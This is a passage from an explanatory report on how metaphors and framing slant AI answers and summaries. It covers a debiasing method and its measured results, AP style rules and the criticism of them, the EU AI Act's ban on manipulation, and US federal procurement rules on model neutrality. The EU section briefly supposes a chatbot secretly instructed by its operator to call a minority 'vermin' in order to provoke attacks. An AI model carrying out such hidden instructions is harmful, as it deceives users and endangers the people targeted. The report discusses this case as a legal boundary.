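The remedies so far deal with the metaphors in a finished text, but a user's wording can also sway the model's answer, as it did in the POLI-SHIFT tests. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tested a method for making models less sensitive to how a question is worded. The model answers the question, then rewrites it with the opposite framing. For example, "men are more rational than women" might become "women are more emotional than men". The model then writes itself a guideline for answering both versions fairly and revises its first answer.

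Lim and colleagues measured "framing disparity", the bias in answers to positively worded prompts minus the bias in answers to negatively worded ones. One of their tests asked about people in short scenarios that didn't contain enough information to answer, so the correct reply was always "unknown". On this test, the method cut framing disparity by 92% and overall bias by 93%, averaged across eight models.

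It did less well on a test of whether models give harmful answers to prompts about stereotypes, where it made Llama 3.1 8B safer but not much more consistent. Without the method, the model gave harmful answers to 6.3% of positively worded prompts and 3.2% of negatively worded ones. With it, the published averages imply rates of about 2.6% and 0.9%. The gap shrank from 3.1 points to 1.7, but positively worded prompts went from being twice as likely to get a harmful answer to nearly three times as likely. The second ratio is imprecise because so few harmful answers were left.

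The method would need changes before it could handle metaphors. "Beast" has no natural opposite, as "more rational" does, so the model would have to compare the metaphor with a plain version or invent a competing metaphor. There is also no correct answer like "unknown" when somebody asks what to do about crime. The main tests used small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

The method needs four requests to the model for every question instead of one, so a developer could save money by using it only for political questions. If 5.75% of conversations are political, as Anthropic found for American users of Claude, and these are of average length, total requests would rise by about 17% instead of 300%. But the developer would first need a reliable way to recognise political questions.

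### Rules about words

Newsrooms have for years told journalists which metaphors to avoid. In March 2021, as the number of unaccompanied children crossing the southern US border rose sharply, an Associated Press editor sent staff a memo telling them to avoid "imagery conjuring war or natural disaster" because it could portray migrants as a harmful influence (Daniszewski, 2021, *Describing what's happening at the US border*). The words to avoid included "onslaught", "tidal wave", "flood", "surge", "invasion" and "army".

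Daniszewski wanted numbers instead, such as a comparison with the border encounters of 2019. He also told journalists to be very careful about calling the situation a crisis themselves, though they could quote other people who did. The memo combines two of the remedies above: plain language in reporters' own descriptions and attribution of other people's terms. Its suggested wording still includes a metaphor, describing the US authorities as "scrambling for space".

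Rules like this are easier to write than to enforce. Latino Reporter's *Major news outlets use inflammatory language to describe migrants* lists the AP itself among the organisations that used "surge", "wave" or "flood" despite calls to stop. A developer could search every summary for banned words before anyone reads it. But a simple search would also flag reports of real floods, and it would miss "pouring in" unless someone had added that phrase to the list.

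#### Is the rule itself a slant?

Conservatives have long argued that the AP's rules favour the left by banning the right's vocabulary. Axios' *MAGA's list of AP grievances* (2025) collects their complaints, several of which concern metaphors. The AP's stylebook discourages "anchor babies", "chain migration" and "catch and release", a phrase borrowed from fishing, and describes the last two as terms used by people who want to restrict immigration. The Washington Examiner's *Associated Press denies that border crisis is a crisis* responded to the 2021 memo by calling the situation "absolutely a crisis".

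Some on the left also doubt that a style guide can be neutral. Current Affairs' *How the AP Stylebook Warps Reality to Serve Power* argues that such guides always lean one way or the other, whatever they claim. Supporters of Palestinian rights have complained about the AP's rule against calling the West Bank and Gaza "Palestine".

The AP told Axios that it doesn't follow any particular agenda and that its customers can choose which of its rules to use. In practice, though, even conservative newspapers mostly printed the AP's new wording when it dropped "illegal immigrant", and Djourelova's study suggests that this shifted some readers' opinions. Keeping the old term would have affected readers too, so neither choice was neutral in its effects.

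Literal words have implications too, so removing metaphors doesn't solve this. According to ACES's *AP announces stylebook changes; “healthcare” tops list* (2026), the latest AP stylebook prefers "crash" to "accident" where negligence may be involved, since "accident" suggests that nobody was to blame. The choice of baseline can also affect how a number is understood. A rise in border crossings looks less unusual when compared with 2019 than with the previous month.

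Perfectly neutral wording is probably impossible, but some wording is more slanted than other wording. Calling migration a "tidal wave" is more slanted than giving a figure for border crossings, because readers can check only the figure. Editors can also apply the same rule to every side. A newsroom that won't write about a "flood" of migrants but will write about an "epidemic" of gun violence is inconsistent, and its critics would be right to point it out. Developers could apply the same test to the instructions they give a model.

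### The European ban on manipulation

Now suppose that an AI summary says "an epidemic of car theft" where the article said "a rise". Would that break the law?

Metaphor framing by AI systems is almost certainly not illegal in itself in the European Union. Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, to influence people. Radel-Cormann, of the European Audiovisual Observatory, notes that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and that the European Commission adopted guidelines on it two days later. The guidelines aren't binding. The law firm Freshfields says that each case needs its own assessment and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on the ban's meaning.

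A regulator would have to prove several things about "epidemic", going by the elements listed in Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*:

- The system used a banned technique. The word is in plain sight, and the crime experiments never established that readers failed to notice such words, so it is hard to call it subliminal.
- The technique had the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. An unintended effect can be enough here, but the experiments mostly measured opinions, and the average shift was tiny.
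- Significant harm resulted or was reasonably likely. Slightly higher support for hiring police officers hardly qualifies.

The ban also allows ordinary persuasion. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines describe personalised advertising as "not inherently manipulative" as long as it avoids the banned techniques. If targeted advertising can be legal, a stock metaphor in a news summary surely can be too. The ban would more plausibly cover a chatbot secretly instructed by its operator to describe a minority as vermin in order to provoke attacks on them.

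The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to assess and reduce several serious risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers.

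The code fits the research on metaphors better than Article 5 does because it covers beliefs. But an occasional metaphor such as "epidemic" isn't strategic. The relevant evidence would be a test showing that a model could run an effective influence campaign, which might include metaphors. A developer could comply fully with the code without counting the metaphors in its model's everyday summaries.

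### American rules on what the government buys

American federal rules come closer to regulating how a model words its answers, but they cover only the AI that the government buys, not the version of a chatbot that the public uses.

In a July 2025 executive order, President Trump required the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), sets out how agencies should apply the order. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

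The word "intentionally" limits how the memo applies to metaphors. If a model learned to say "epidemic" from old newspapers, nobody encoded a judgment on purpose. To prove a violation, an agency would need evidence such as a hidden instruction to use the word, and a reason to consider the word partisan. Agencies can ask vendors for the standing instructions that guide a model's answers, which might contain such evidence. But Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate their own models.

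The contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) says that, by default, a model's answers must not "intentionally embed partisan framing in generic informational queries". Another part, which doesn't mention intent, bars the model from systematically favouring any viewpoint by default. A metaphor could plausibly violate that part, but the department would need to show that the model repeatedly used the beast metaphor in answers to plain questions about crime, and that people associate the metaphor with tougher policing. The clause also requires tests for bias, including paired prompts where feasible, but paired prompts would miss a metaphor that appears in both answers. A contractor that broke the rule would get a chance to fix the problem before the department withheld payment.

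The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many agencies use, has softened its rules. Its June 2026 draft would have required contractors to "ensure" that their models were neutral, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final version dropped the ban on partisan judgments and calls only for "reasonable efforts" to make answers factual and objective. It took effect on 19 October.

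The final clause still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using a model at any time. A company could therefore lose government business over a metaphor without anyone proving that it was intentional or changed a reader's mind.

The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that following the White House rules is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the contract language to the risk of what it is buying.

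Critics' objection to the AP's rules also applies to these. Trump's order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the "ideological dogmas" that a neutral model must not favour, and many Americans would call that choice partisan. GSA's June draft kept the ban on dogma but removed the example, which left the government to decide case by case what counts as dogma.
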